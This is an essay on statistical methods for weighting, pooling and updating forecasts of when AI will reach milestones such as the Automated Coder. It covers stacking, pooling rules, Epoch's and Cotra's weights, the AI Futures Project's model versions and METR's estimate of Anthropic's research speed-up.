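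Bayesian model averaging multiplies each model's prior weight by the probability it gave to the data, then rescales the results to add up to one. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) points out that the usual version assumes an M-closed problem, meaning that one of the candidate models is true. If so, the weight gradually moves to that model. If not, the weight still moves to a single model, the one closest to the truth, according to *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017). *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) calls the results spurious and overconfident in M-open problems, where none of the candidates is true.

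Stacking chooses weights by predictive accuracy. It uses the leave-one-out score from the comparison of growth curves, but applies it to the combination instead of to each model separately. The analyst looks for the weights *w* that maximise

Σ ln(Σ *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ(observation *i* | all the other observations))

where the outer sum runs over observations and the inner one over models.

For example, two models might estimate how often a newly released AI system will beat a published trend line. Model A predicts 30% and model B predicts 80%, but the true rate is 50%. The table shows what each method does if the models start with equal weights and exactly half of the new systems beat the trend.

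| New systems observed | Averaging: weight on A | Averaging: forecast | Stacking: weight on A | Stacking: forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 94% | 33% | 60% | 50% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 30% | 60% | 50% |

When none of the candidate models is true, more data make model averaging more certain of a wrong one. Stacking instead looks for the mixture of models that predicts best, so a 60% weight on model A is its share of that mixture, not the probability that A is true.

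The methods also treat near-copies differently. If someone adds a duplicate of model A and gives all three models equal prior weights, A and its copy together start with two-thirds of the weight, instead of the half that A had alone. Stacking would split A's 60% between the two copies and leave the forecast unchanged. Near-copies are common in AI forecasting. For example, Kwa derived his eight-parameter model from the AI Futures Model, so a forecaster who weights the two as if they were independent counts many of the same assumptions twice.

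*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) recommends stacking for a system in which a language model writes the candidate models, because there is no reason to expect any of them to be true. The same is true of candidates written by people, but stacking needs observed outcomes, and no one has yet observed an Automated Coder (AC). A very short record wouldn't help much either, because after a single outcome, stacking gives all the weight to whichever model assigned it the highest probability.

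A forecaster could stack models on short-range results such as next year's time horizons, but those results may not be informative about later dates. Moss's four growth curves had similar predictive scores but very different forecasts. Models also change before they can build up a record. The AI Futures team changed the structure of its model in the summer of 2026, so past accuracy would apply only partly to the new version. In practice, forecasters set the weights for long-range models by judgement, much as they do the inputs.

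### Two rules for pooling probabilities

Forecasters who have settled on weights still need a rule for applying them. A linear pool averages the probabilities. The geometric mean of odds converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together with the weights as exponents, and converts the result back. If two sources give 90% and 1% and have equal weights:

linear pool = (90% + 1%) / 2 = 45.5%

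geometric mean of odds = √(9 × 1/99) = 0.30, or about 23%

The linear pool is correct if one of the two sources is right and the forecaster has no idea which. The geometric mean of the odds is better when the sources are people who have each weighed everything they know. The logarithm of the odds measures the strength of evidence, so the geometric mean averages how strong each person thinks the evidence is.

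The geometric mean is very sensitive to extreme probabilities. If the lower source gives 0.01% instead of 1%, the linear pool falls from 45.5% to 45.0%, but the geometric mean falls from 23% to 3%. If any source gives 0%, the geometric mean is 0% whatever the other sources give. This is a serious drawback because few people can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

The geometric mean gives the same answer whether the sources update on new evidence before or after someone pools them. With a likelihood ratio of 3, that answer is 47%. The linear pool gives 50% if each source updates first and the weights stay fixed, but 71% if the forecaster pools first. The results differ because updating the pool also shifts weight towards the source that gave the evidence a higher probability, while fixed weights leave out this shift.

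Neither rule goes beyond the range of its inputs. If two people start at 50% and each reaches 70% on separate evidence, their combined evidence supports 84%, but both rules return 70%. People who forecast AI progress share most of their evidence, so for them 70% is probably closer to the right answer.

The August AI Futures forecasts for AC, by Halstead, Kokotajlo and Lifland, show where the choice of rule matters. The three don't publish a combined forecast. In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, one reader objected that if Lifland and Kokotajlo couldn't persuade each other, their analysis wouldn't persuade him much either. Another thought the differences themselves were informative. The table pools the three forecasts with equal weights. It uses the lognormal curve fitted earlier for Kokotajlo, and lognormals with a different width on each side of the median for Halstead and Lifland.

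| Pooling rule | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | February 2027 | September 2028 | January 2047 |
| Geometric mean of odds | February 2027 | September 2028 | August 2035 |

The rules give dates within a month of each other up to the median, but their 90% dates differ by more than 11 years. Kokotajlo's curve gives almost no chance that AC takes longer than a decade, and in the geometric mean this near-zero probability outweighs his colleagues' higher ones. It comes from the lognormal formula, since he gave no date beyond his 90% point. The heavier-tailed log-Student *t* curve fits his three dates equally well, and using it moves the geometric mean's 90% date to 2039 and the linear pool's by only about a year.

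### Epoch AI's review of 2023

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed five models and five judgement-based forecasts of transformative or general AI, and asked eight of its staff to weight them. Of the models, they gave the highest weights to Cotra's biological anchors and to semi-informative priors, a base-rate approach that generalises Laplace's rule. A third model, on phase transitions, is based on how many doublings of the world economy usually separate one mode of production from the next. Of the other two, one estimates what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and the other estimates when people will be able to simulate a whole human brain.

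| Model | Average weight | Range among staff | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 to 0.83 | 47% | 78% |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 to 0.50 | 11% | 20% |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.29 | 8% | 21% |
| Insights | 0.03 | 0 to 0.15 | 8% | 15% |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0 to 0.07 | 25% | 88% |

Epoch combined the models with a linear pool and got a median of 2089. It pooled the judgement-based forecasts separately, using the geometric mean of odds, and got 2045. Samotsvety's forecast had the largest weight in that group (0.40), followed by Metaculus (0.23), Cotra's personal forecast (0.17), one by Holden Karnofsky (0.12) and a 2022 survey of AI researchers (0.08).

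Epoch used two rules because a model is a set of assumptions that may or may not hold, while a judgement-based forecast already takes many considerations into account. It therefore asked staff how likely each model was to be essentially accurate, and put the answers into the law of total probability. That law requires the models to be mutually exclusive, and these aren't. Semi-informative priors deliberately ignore most of what people know about AI systems, so they could be a sound starting point even if the biological anchors are accurate. Epoch also rescaled each person's weights to add up to one, which left no room for the possibility that all five models are badly wrong. Epoch warned that the weights were a rough guide to relative trustworthiness rather than exact probabilities, but its formula uses them as probabilities.

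The disagreement among staff matters more than the averages suggest. If we apply the weights of the person who most favoured biological anchors to the probabilities in the table, we get a 41% chance by 2050 and 69% by 2100. The weights of the person who least favoured them give 16% and 33%, which puts the median after 2100. The same staff also disagreed about how to weight the judgement-based forecasts, giving Cotra's personal forecast, for instance, weights from 0.05 to 0.47. But those forecasts were much closer together, so a linear pool of them gives between 54% and 59% by 2050 whichever person's weights we use.

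Epoch reported that the combined dates were even more sensitive to the pooling rule than to the weights. This doesn't hold for the probabilities in the table. With the average weights, switching to the geometric mean of odds lowers the chance by 2050 from 29% to 24% and leaves the chance by 2100 at 51%. The median date is fragile because Epoch's combined curve rises by only about half a percentage point a year in the second half of the century, so a difference of three points moves the median by roughly six years.

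Choices about curve fitting can easily make that much difference. Epoch's pooled figure for 2100 was 54% instead of 51%, probably because Epoch averaged gamma curves fitted to the forecasts rather than the listed probabilities. A straight line through the listed averages for 2050 and 2100 crosses 50% in the late 2090s. The fitting also distorted some of the judgement-based forecasts. Karnofsky had given a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. Epoch fitted a curve to only the last two figures, which implied a 24% chance by 2030. Epoch warned that such curves would miss important parts of what people believed.

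The 44-year gap between the two medians doesn't show whether judgement is better than modelling. Epoch thought that most of the judgement-based forecasters were extrapolating from recent progress in machine learning, while three of the five models rely on long-run base rates and put a lot of probability on dates centuries away. The two groups also overlap, because Cotra derived her personal forecast from her own model and Karnofsky drew on several of the models. Epoch's dates are now mainly of historical interest. Metaculus's median, for example, moved from 2039 when Epoch recorded it in October 2022 to about 2033 by early 2026.

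### Cotra's weights over her anchors

Half of Epoch's model pool was itself a weighted mixture. Cotra's 2020 report weights several estimates of how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, ranging from 10^24 to 10^52 operations.

| Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|
| Brain-sized neural network, short training problems | 20% |
| Brain-sized neural network, medium-length problems | 30% |
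| Brain-sized neural network, long problems | 15% |
| Neural network sized by the human genome | 10% |
| All the computation performed by evolution | 10% |
| Computation by one brain over a human lifetime | 5% |
| None of these is enough | 10% |

The length of the training problems matters because a system that must work for a long time before it gets useful feedback needs more computation to learn. Cotra's weights are judgements, but unlike Epoch's they can sensibly be read as probabilities, because the anchors are rival estimates of a single number and only one can be closest. Cotra kept 10% for the possibility that they are all too low. A linear pool is therefore the natural rule.

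In a linear pool, moving ten percentage points of weight from one anchor to another can change the forecast for any year by at most ten points, and by much less if the two anchors give similar dates. For example, moving weight from short problems to evolution would change the forecast far more than moving it to medium-length problems. Epoch's staff then halved these effects by giving the report a weight of 0.50. Evolution ended up with 5% of Epoch's model pool, although Epoch's staff never weighted it separately.

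The weights also mattered less than some of the other inputs. By 2022, Cotra's personal median was 2040, 12 years earlier than the date Epoch took from her original report. According to Epoch, she used the same model, but with a lower bar for what counts as transformative AI and more confidence that larger deep learning systems would reach it.

### Three ways of locating the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts mix three versions of one model. All three simulate the growth of effective compute in the same way but differ in how they estimate the amount AC requires.

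The time-horizon version, the only one until 2026, extrapolates the relation between effective compute and METR's time horizons to a horizon that the forecaster considers sufficient for AC.

The uplift version uses the part of the model that calculates how much coding people and AI agents get done together at each level of capability. Forecasters set two of its inputs, today's coding uplift and how long uplift minus 1 currently takes to double. These determine how quickly AI takes over the remaining coding tasks, and the model then calculates the capability level at which AI alone is worth more than the human engineers.

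The revenue version relates the leading developer's annualised revenue to its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), then extrapolates to the revenue the forecaster expects a company to have when it achieves AC. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The authors expect growth to slow, and use medians of five- to sevenfold a year. With the index rising by 15 points a year, revenue would then grow tenfold for every 18 to 21 points. If AC required a hundred times today's revenue, this slowdown would delay it by four to ten months.

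Each author chose their own weights for the three versions, and uplift got the most weight. Kokotajlo gave it about half. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog quoted the figure from his forecast page as 49.9%, presumably because the model chooses a version at random for each simulation. On its own, his uplift version forecast AC for October 2027, with a 10% chance by November 2026 and a 90% chance by May 2031.

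The authors favour uplift because they find it easier to estimate AC's uplift than its time horizon or revenue. They also think uplift minus 1 grows more nearly exponentially with capability. Revenue is a less direct indicator of coding ability. It also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers, which the authors could account for only by adjusting the inputs by feel. Several readers trusted revenue least. One pointed out that pilot projects and vendor-financed deals could keep revenue rising while capability stood still. Another objected that competition could hold revenue down even as capability improved.

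All three versions estimate the same threshold, so they could all be roughly right at once, and these weights aren't probabilities that one is true and the other two false. A mixture nevertheless combines them as if only one were correct and the forecaster didn't know which. That is a cautious choice, and it means agreement among the versions doesn't make the forecast narrower, since mixing three identical distributions returns the same distribution.

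### Whether agreement adds confidence

The three versions agreed closely, which is why Kokotajlo made his final forecast slightly more confident than the mixture.

The formula for correlated experts shows roughly how much confidence agreement between methods can justify. If each method has a standard error of one year and the errors are independent, the average of three has a standard error of about seven months. This rises to about ten months if the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, and to almost 12 if it is 0.9, in which case the second and third methods add very little.

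The correlation is probably high. The versions share a simulation, so a mistake in the projected supply of computing power would move all three dates in the same direction. Kokotajlo also set all the inputs by judgement. He didn't calculate beforehand what they implied, but someone who already expects AC in about two years may find a threshold plausible partly because it fits that expectation. Lifland had even seen the output of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift inputs.

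Kokotajlo had also revised his time-horizon inputs before anyone compared the three methods. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, lowered the horizon he required for AC from three years to one and shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four. On a plain exponential, a horizon 3.5 doublings short of one year would reach the required level in 14 months with the new inputs and 28 months with the old ones. The real model isn't a plain exponential, but the comparison shows that the agreement between the methods depended on recent judgements. New evidence supported at least the change in doubling time, since METR had introduced a new set of tasks and measured several more models.

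Kokotajlo found further support in the comparison with *AI 2027*, which he had helped to write. If progress ran at 60% of the scenario's pace instead of 75%, AC would still arrive in early 2028. The pace estimate is itself a weighted combination, ranging from 70% to 90% depending on which metrics the team includes and how it averages them. The metric with the largest error was public awareness of AI, which has little to do with how soon AI can automate coding.

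Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7-fold speed-up from METR's assessment in November. Kokotajlo's August model had given such a speed-up a very low probability. We would expect this mismatch if the three methods shared an error, but it isn't conclusive, because METR's estimate is partly a judgement and concerns the pace of progress instead of the date of AC.

The November update presented six methods, with central dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on figures from Anthropic itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent methods would be.

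### Adjusting the result by hand

The AI Futures authors adjust the result after weighting their methods. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for AC from late 2030, the model's output, to mid-2032, and his 90% date from 2062 to 2085. He gave the same reasons as he did the following August. Kokotajlo moved his median from 2029 to 2030, although his own intuition favoured earlier dates. In August 2026, Halstead cut his probability of AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from almost 90% to 80%.

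The basic case for such changes is that modellers know of things their model omits, and making a rough allowance for them gives a better forecast than ignoring them. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* makes a related argument in reply to titotal's call for plans that don't depend on any forecast of how AI goes. It concedes that nobody should rely on the model completely, but holds that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". An adjustment can also correct different parts of a model in different directions. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AC was a year and a half later than the model's, while his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) was a year and a half earlier, because he expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted.

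The evidence that adjustments improve accuracy is weak. Lifland's main example is his adjustment to the group's model from early 2025, which put the superhuman coder, a milestone slightly more demanding than AC, in December 2028. He chose 2030 instead, and in August 2026 he thought that date looked more accurate. By then the team had found errors in the old model that made its dates too early, as he had feared. But in November, he and his colleagues forecast that SAR, a still more advanced milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, December 2028 was already too late, and his adjustment made the forecast worse.

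Adjustments can also make a set of forecasts inconsistent. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog noticed that Kokotajlo's adjusted medians put TED-AI in November 2028 and SAR in December 2028, although TED-AI is supposed to come later. This can happen when someone adjusts each milestone's forecast separately. Halstead used a safer method for TED-AI. He gave more weight to simulation runs with later AC dates until the runs matched his adjusted AC forecast, then took the TED-AI dates from the same runs, each of which still had its milestones in a possible order.

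The main objection is that readers cannot see how an adjustment was chosen, even though it decides the final forecast. Lifland's adjustment in December 2025 made the wait for AC about a third longer, and its size did not come from an equation or dataset. Readers can examine 33 parameters and still not know why the final date is 2032 instead of 2031. A forecaster could also use the adjustment, perhaps without realising it, to return to the date they believed before building the model.

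The AI Futures team partly answers this objection by publishing the model's output next to the adjusted forecast, with the reasons for the adjustment. Anyone who distrusts the adjustment can use the unadjusted figure. But the team doesn't always publish how much each reason changed the forecast. Halstead lists evidence of rapid progress in research taste and higher expected spending on computing power, which both favour earlier dates. He also lists possible bottlenecks in AI systems' judgement and alignment, and unknown problems, which favour later ones, but the reader sees only the net effect of all these reasons.

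Halstead's adjustment is roughly equivalent to adding another model to the mixture, one in which progress stalls for a decade, with a weight of about one in eight. Cutting 70% to 60% has the same effect as giving the original model a weight of 86% and the remaining 14% to a scenario in which AC doesn't arrive by 2030. Cutting 90% to 80% implies a weight of 11% for a scenario in which it doesn't arrive by 2035. Expressing the adjustment as a weight lets other forecasters discuss it and compare it with their own.

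## Updating models and their weights when evidence arrives

A forecaster who sets weights by judgement can still update them when evidence arrives. If each model gives a probability for the evidence, Bayes' rule determines the new weights. The update is easy to follow in base-rate models, where the only evidence is that a milestone hasn't happened yet. It was much harder to follow in November 2026, when METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace.

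### Updating between two base rates

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. In the simplest version, each calendar year is a trial, and every trial has the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster picks a number *N* so that the chance in the first year is 1/*N*. After *n* years of failure, the chance in the next year is

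1/(*N* + *n*)

The update works as if the forecaster had already seen *N* trials with one success and then added *n* failures. Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. In 1956, it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, which is why Davidson wanted a more flexible rule.

Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to *N* = 10 and *N* = 1,000. Under each rule, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (*N* − 1)/(*N* + *n* − 1). The table applies this formula to the 64 years from 1956 to 2020.

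| | *N* = 10 | *N* = 1,000 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI in the first year | 10% | 0.1% | 5.05% |
| Probability of 64 failures | 12.3% | 94.0% | 53.2% |
| Weight after 64 failures | 12% | 88% | – |
| Chance of AGI in the next year | 1.35% | 0.09% | 0.24% |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 | 18% | 1.5% | 3.4% |

The failures lower the forecast both by reducing the chance of success under each rule and by shifting weight towards the rule that gave failure a higher probability. A forecaster who updated each rule but left the weights equal would get 9.7% by 2036, almost three times the correct figure.

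Even so, 64 years of failure is fairly weak evidence. It favours *N* = 1,000 by 7.6 to 1, whereas two independent results with a likelihood ratio of 3 each would give 9 to 1. Davidson also considered giving some weight to the hypothesis that AGI is impossible. That hypothesis makes failure certain, so it gains weight with each year that passes without AGI.

The result depends on three inputs set by judgement, including *N* and the start date. *N* has to come from analogies with other ambitious research goals. Counting from 2012 instead of 1956 raises the chance for 2021 from 1.4% to 5.6% if *N* is 10, but makes almost no difference if *N* is 1,000, because a few dozen failures hardly change an estimate that starts so low.

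Finally, the forecaster has to decide what counts as a trial. Davidson also tried definitions based on researchers' time and on the computing power used to develop AI. If a trial is a 1% increase in computing power, a year of 10% growth contains about 10 trials and a year of tenfold growth contains 231. The forecaster then has to choose a new *N* to suit the smaller trials. Davidson's central estimate was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other plausible inputs gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

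The method's major limitation is that it counts only failures to build AGI, so each year without AGI makes the forecast more pessimistic, however much AI systems improved during that year. A forecaster who wants to learn from that improvement needs a model that predicts how AI systems will improve before AGI arrives.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training computation, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and internal surveys. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but didn't otherwise pay it.

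The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. Its chart, reproduced in the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (凤凰网, 2026), shows annual gains rising from about 15 points to about 29, a ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they account for some of the apparent acceleration.

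Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though some disagreement remained. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and METR was less sure about broader ones.

Forecasts of takeoff depend on what caused the acceleration. If AI caused it, better AI should speed up research further. If it came from a few good ideas by human researchers, later milestones would arrive sooner, but more such ideas wouldn't necessarily follow. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but thought other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025.

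This attribution is hard to reconcile with a constant pace. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate all year, the other causes must have shrunk about as fast as AI's contribution grew. It seems more likely that the pace kept rising, in which case 1.9 is an average and the latest figure is higher. METR lists recent increases in some growth rates among the reasons its estimate could be too low. It also lists reasons the estimate could be too high, including AECI's focus on tasks with checkable answers, an unusually slow period at Anthropic before the end of 2025, and non-AI causes that METR may have underrated.

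Outsiders can't investigate this further, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. The cuts included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and, as 凤凰网 notes, the evidence about training computation. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, but it couldn't overrule the redactions. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes would have revealed commercial secrets and helped other developers speed up too.

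One reason to trust METR's judgement anyway is that METR had expected diminishing returns to prevent a large acceleration, so it wasn't confirming its own forecast. Another is that Anthropic's private figures were similar. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of two. The private version had a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. However, these sources aren't independent, since they all start from Anthropic's data.

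### From METR's estimate to a new forecast

Lifland and colleagues responded within a week. They first converted METR's estimate into a speed-up due to AI alone, and got 1.7. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which added to the normal pace of 1 gives about 1.7. The table repeats the calculation for other values that METR considered possible.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | Speed-up due to AI if it caused 50% of the increase | Speed-up due to AI if it caused 80% |
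|---|---|---|
| 1.3, a low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4, using all developers' models | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9, METR's benchmark estimate | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3, a high figure that would not surprise METR | 2.0 | 2.6 |

If the speed-up is at the low end, it is hardly surprising, because Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If it is 1.7 times, all the August forecasts from AI Futures look badly off, since even Kokotajlo's model runs, the most aggressive, gave such a speed-up less than a 4% chance.

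Each run of the AI Futures Model contains a speed-up for November 2026 and a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). The team then kept only the runs whose speed-up matched METR's estimate, without changing the original parameter distributions. The median SAR date in those runs was February 2027.

Requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, as well as 1.7 in November, made the forecast later because it removed many of the faster-growing runs and left runs with a slower build-up. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is still fast, since the part above 1 grows from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling every 3.3 months. But most of the runs that matched only the November figure had been growing even faster.

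Lifland and colleagues compared this with several simpler methods.

| Method | SAR arrives | What the date assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, November condition only | February 2027 | AI keeps speeding up research, as the model predicts |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without further acceleration |
| Research uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | The uplift from each extra point keeps rising at a steady rate |
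| Share of Anthropic's research work at each level of automation | Late 2027 | The recent trend continues |
| Staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 | Uplift grows exponentially and the estimates are accurate |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain an explosion |

The date for uplift per ECI point depends on how much AI helped in the past. It is December if staff have reported their past uplift accurately, and July if AI made no meaningful difference a year ago, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within twelve months. To choose between these dates, forecasters have to decide how far to trust old surveys.

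The filtered model gives a much earlier date than the extrapolation of taste, partly because it includes further automation. It also starts from a higher level, with AI in the median filtered run already having the research taste of a typical human researcher in September 2026. The extrapolation assumes less and still puts SAR in 2027, so the 2027 forecast doesn't depend entirely on filtering, though it does require recent progress at Anthropic to have been as fast as METR estimated.

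The team also calculated that a 1.7-fold speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Earlier in the year, according to a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, the team had graded uplift at 17% of what the scenario predicted. AI may have improved that much between the two assessments, but such a large swing also suggests that at least one estimate was poor or that they measured different things.

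### What filtering does well and where it breaks

Filtering applies Bayes' rule without requiring anyone to specify a likelihood for each parameter. It also updates all the parameters together. A run with slow growth in research taste can pass the filter only if something else in it compensates, such as plenty of computing power for experiments. Adjusting parameters one at a time could easily produce a combination that doesn't fit the observation. Because each remaining run is a whole trajectory, filtering also updates forecasts of later milestones, including Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).

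In practice, few simulation runs match the evidence. With Kokotajlo's August settings, fewer than 400 runs in 10,000 would reach 1.7 by November, and even fewer would land close to 1.7 and also match a figure for May. If 100 runs match, sampling error alone could put the reported median anywhere from about the 40th to the 60th percentile of the true distribution. Running more simulations solves this problem.

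The simulation runs that match the evidence come from the tails of the priors, and running more simulations doesn't change that. The modelers chose those distributions mainly to represent what they thought likely, and the formula for each distribution set the probabilities of extreme values. When the evidence is surprising, the widths of these distributions determine which parameter's estimate changes most.

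Suppose a forecaster scores AI's research ability on a scale where SAR is 100. A year ago the forecaster put AI at 16 and expected it to gain 2 points a month, which would bring it to 40 today. A reliable new test gives 55. Perhaps AI was better a year ago than the forecaster thought, or it has improved faster than expected.

| Explanation of the extra 15 points | Monthly gain | Time until SAR |
|---|---|---|
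| All from a higher starting level | 2 | 22.5 months |
| Mostly starting level, because that prior was twice as wide | 2.25 | 20 months |
| Mostly growth, because that prior was twice as wide | 3 | 15 months |
| All from faster growth | 3.25 | 14 months |

The middle rows assume bell-curve priors, so Bayes' rule divides the surprise between the two explanations in proportion to the priors' variances. The forecaster may have chosen the widths of these priors with little thought, yet that choice shifts SAR by five months. A second test result from six months ago would help separate the two explanations. The May 2026 condition serves the same purpose in the AI Futures forecast, so if the May figure is sound, the forecast that uses both dates deserves more trust than the February one.

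Filtering on 1.7 also treats METR's estimate as exact. Suppose a forecaster had given a 70% chance to a speed-up of 1.2, 26% to 1.4 and 4% to 1.7. An exact measurement of 1.7 would leave only the last possibility. But METR's methods might also produce this estimate when the true speed-up is lower. If METR was half as likely to get 1.7 when the true speed-up was 1.4 as when it was 1.7, and a tenth as likely when it was 1.2, the probabilities of 1.2, 1.4 and 1.7 become 29%, 54% and 17%, and the average speed-up is 1.39.

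This answer depends heavily on the original 4%. Someone who had started with 50%, 30% and 20% would now give 1.7 a probability of 50%. Forecasters who think their August models were overconfident have good reason to use the wider prior, although they should say they chose it after seeing the evidence. A better filter would keep every run and weight each one by how probable METR's estimate would be if that run were correct. The team could then publish the result for several assumptions about METR's error.

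### Changing parameters, changing structure or doubting the evidence

An observation that was improbable under the model has at least three possible explanations. An unlikely set of parameters may be correct, the model's structure may be wrong, or the observation itself may be wrong. Filtering accounts for only the first. The table gives each explanation an illustrative prior and shows how probable an estimate of 1.7 or more would be under each.

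| Explanation | Prior | Chance of an estimate this high | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and measurement are sound | 85% | 4% | 36% |
| The model's structure is wrong | 10% | 30% | 32% |
| The measurement is much too high | 5% | 60% | 32% |

After one surprising observation, explanations that seemed remote are almost as likely as the favourite. The same reasoning applies to weights on different forecasters. If Kokotajlo's model gave the observation a probability of 4% and a colleague's gave it 1%, equal weights would move to 80% and 20%, because only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. The 80% would show only that Kokotajlo's model gave the observation a higher probability than his colleague's did, not that his model was good.

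To choose between the explanations, forecasters need evidence that is more likely under one than another. They can start with the measurement. In the spring, when Claude Mythos Preview's score first suggested an acceleration, Todd considered four possible explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*: a fluke, Anthropic catching up with competitors, extra computing power, or a real change in the pace of research.

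At that point, the acceleration looked as if it might be a fluke. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for that model, reports that growth had sped up by a factor of 4.28 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.6, but by only 1.86 if it began one model earlier. An estimate that varies this much with the choice of break point depends on very few models. By November, METR had scores for three more internal models, which The Indian Express reports finished training between July and October. If the acceleration were a fluke, the estimate should have shrunk as data accumulated, but according to Mowshowitz, adding the recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9.

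If METR's confidence about training computation is justified, extra computing power is an unlikely explanation. Catching up is still a possible one, and the ratio of 1.4 for all developers fits it reasonably well. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress in ordinary work, as Naam argues from data on internal use at OpenAI and Google. So there are still good reasons to think 1.7 is somewhat too high, but fewer to think that no acceleration occurred.

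If the measurement holds up, the next step is to compare the filtered runs with evidence the filter didn't use. In the typical filtered run, the AI has the research taste of a median human researcher. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI had sped up research mainly by assisting people, with little fully autonomous work. McCandlish summarizes METR's findings as saying that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. This doesn't contradict the filtered runs, because a median researcher might not make those contributions either. A direct test of AI's research taste would be more informative. A result well below the human median would mean that the model reached 1.7 for the wrong reason, and would count against its structure.

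Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as attributing the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research, without significant help from AI. A model in which software improves smoothly, apart from the effect of AI assistance, cannot represent a sudden human discovery. Fitting such a model to a period that contains one will give AI too much credit. Lifland and colleagues tried to avoid this by using METR's 80% share, but that share is METR's guess. Someone who suspects that such discoveries are common should change the model's structure to allow for them, which would widen the forecast in both directions.

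The AI Futures team considered changes to both the model's parameters and its structure to explain the error, but reached no firm conclusion. Until it does, a sensible forecaster would keep several repaired versions and give each a weight, instead of choosing the first one that reproduces 1.7. A structural change made to fit one number will always fit that number, so it should get little credit for the fit.

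### Overreaction or overdue correction

Lifland's median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027, mainly because of one report whose best evidence he hadn't seen. In a post on these revisions, Zvi Mowshowitz worried that some people were updating too far, too fast and treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility. He put the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. The AI Futures authors all consider it likely, so their disagreement with him about the probability could be fairly small.

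Mowshowitz also thought that many of these revisions were corrections people should have made months earlier. His own forecast changed little in November because he had already made his large changes. He meant this as a criticism, but it is also the main argument in the forecasters' defence. If he is right, the November jump looks excessive only because their earlier forecasts were wrong.

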